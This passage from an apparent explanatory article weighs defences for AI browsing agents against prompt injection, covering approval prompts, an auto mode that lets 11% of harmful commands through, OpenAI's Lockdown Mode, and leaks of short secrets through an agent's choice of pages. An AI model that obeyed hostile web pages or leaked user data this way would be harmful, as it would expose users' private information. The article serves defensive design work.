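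Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful commands. Trajectory Labs' attacks, which all failed against auto mode, came from web pages and other outside material, so the two results measure different things.

Approval is most useful where the user can check the destination and the agent rarely needs to ask, as when it asks to open the annex on the regulator's own site. If an overnight run would need approval for each of several hundred pages, the lawyer couldn't check every destination, and a developer would do better to let the agent skip the blocked pages and list them for the lawyer in the morning.

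### Whether strict limits should be the default

OpenAI and Willison both approve of Lockdown Mode, but they draw different conclusions from the fact that it is optional. OpenAI says the mode is "not intended for everyone". Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, said in June 2026 that the mode removes some functionality, but that the trade-off is worthwhile for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk.

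Willison thought the mode looked very good, particularly because its limits don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. But he inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a sufficiently determined attacker.

Both positions can be right. The index rule still lets an attacker learn a short secret from the agent's choice of pages, and Lockdown Mode prevents this during browsing. Willison's inference is sound, although it doesn't show that an ordinary user is likely to have data stolen. OpenAI's argument assumes that most users would lose more usefulness from the restrictions than they would gain in safety, but OpenAI hasn't published a measurement of either. The benchmark results suggest that agents would be much less useful without page reading, but they don't show how much an ordinary user would lose if ChatGPT read only stored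 pages.

The strongest argument against leaving the choice to users is that many will not know when they need the mode. Someone who isn't a prominent target may still connect a mailbox full of bank letters and password resets, and a hostile web page can attack every agent that reads it, regardless of whose agent it is.

Developers could instead set the limits according to what the agent can access. An agent with no private data has little to leak, so it can safely have freer access to the web, as long as it runs outside any internal network. The stricter limits could then turn on automatically when someone connects a mailbox or a folder of case files. Anthropic similarly advises developers to use its fetch tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive.

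Turning off Lockdown Mode for a single chat only partly achieves this, because the mode doesn't affect ChatGPT's memory. A chat with live access can still contain personal facts from earlier conversations unless the user has turned memory off.

The lawyer can apply the same idea by splitting her task. She first finds the annex with an agent that has live web access but no memory, mailbox or case files. She then uploads the PDF to a separate session that can read her files but can't contact outside sites. The search company still learns from her searches which merger interests her, and moving the PDF takes her a minute. But the agent that browses the live web never has her client's price.
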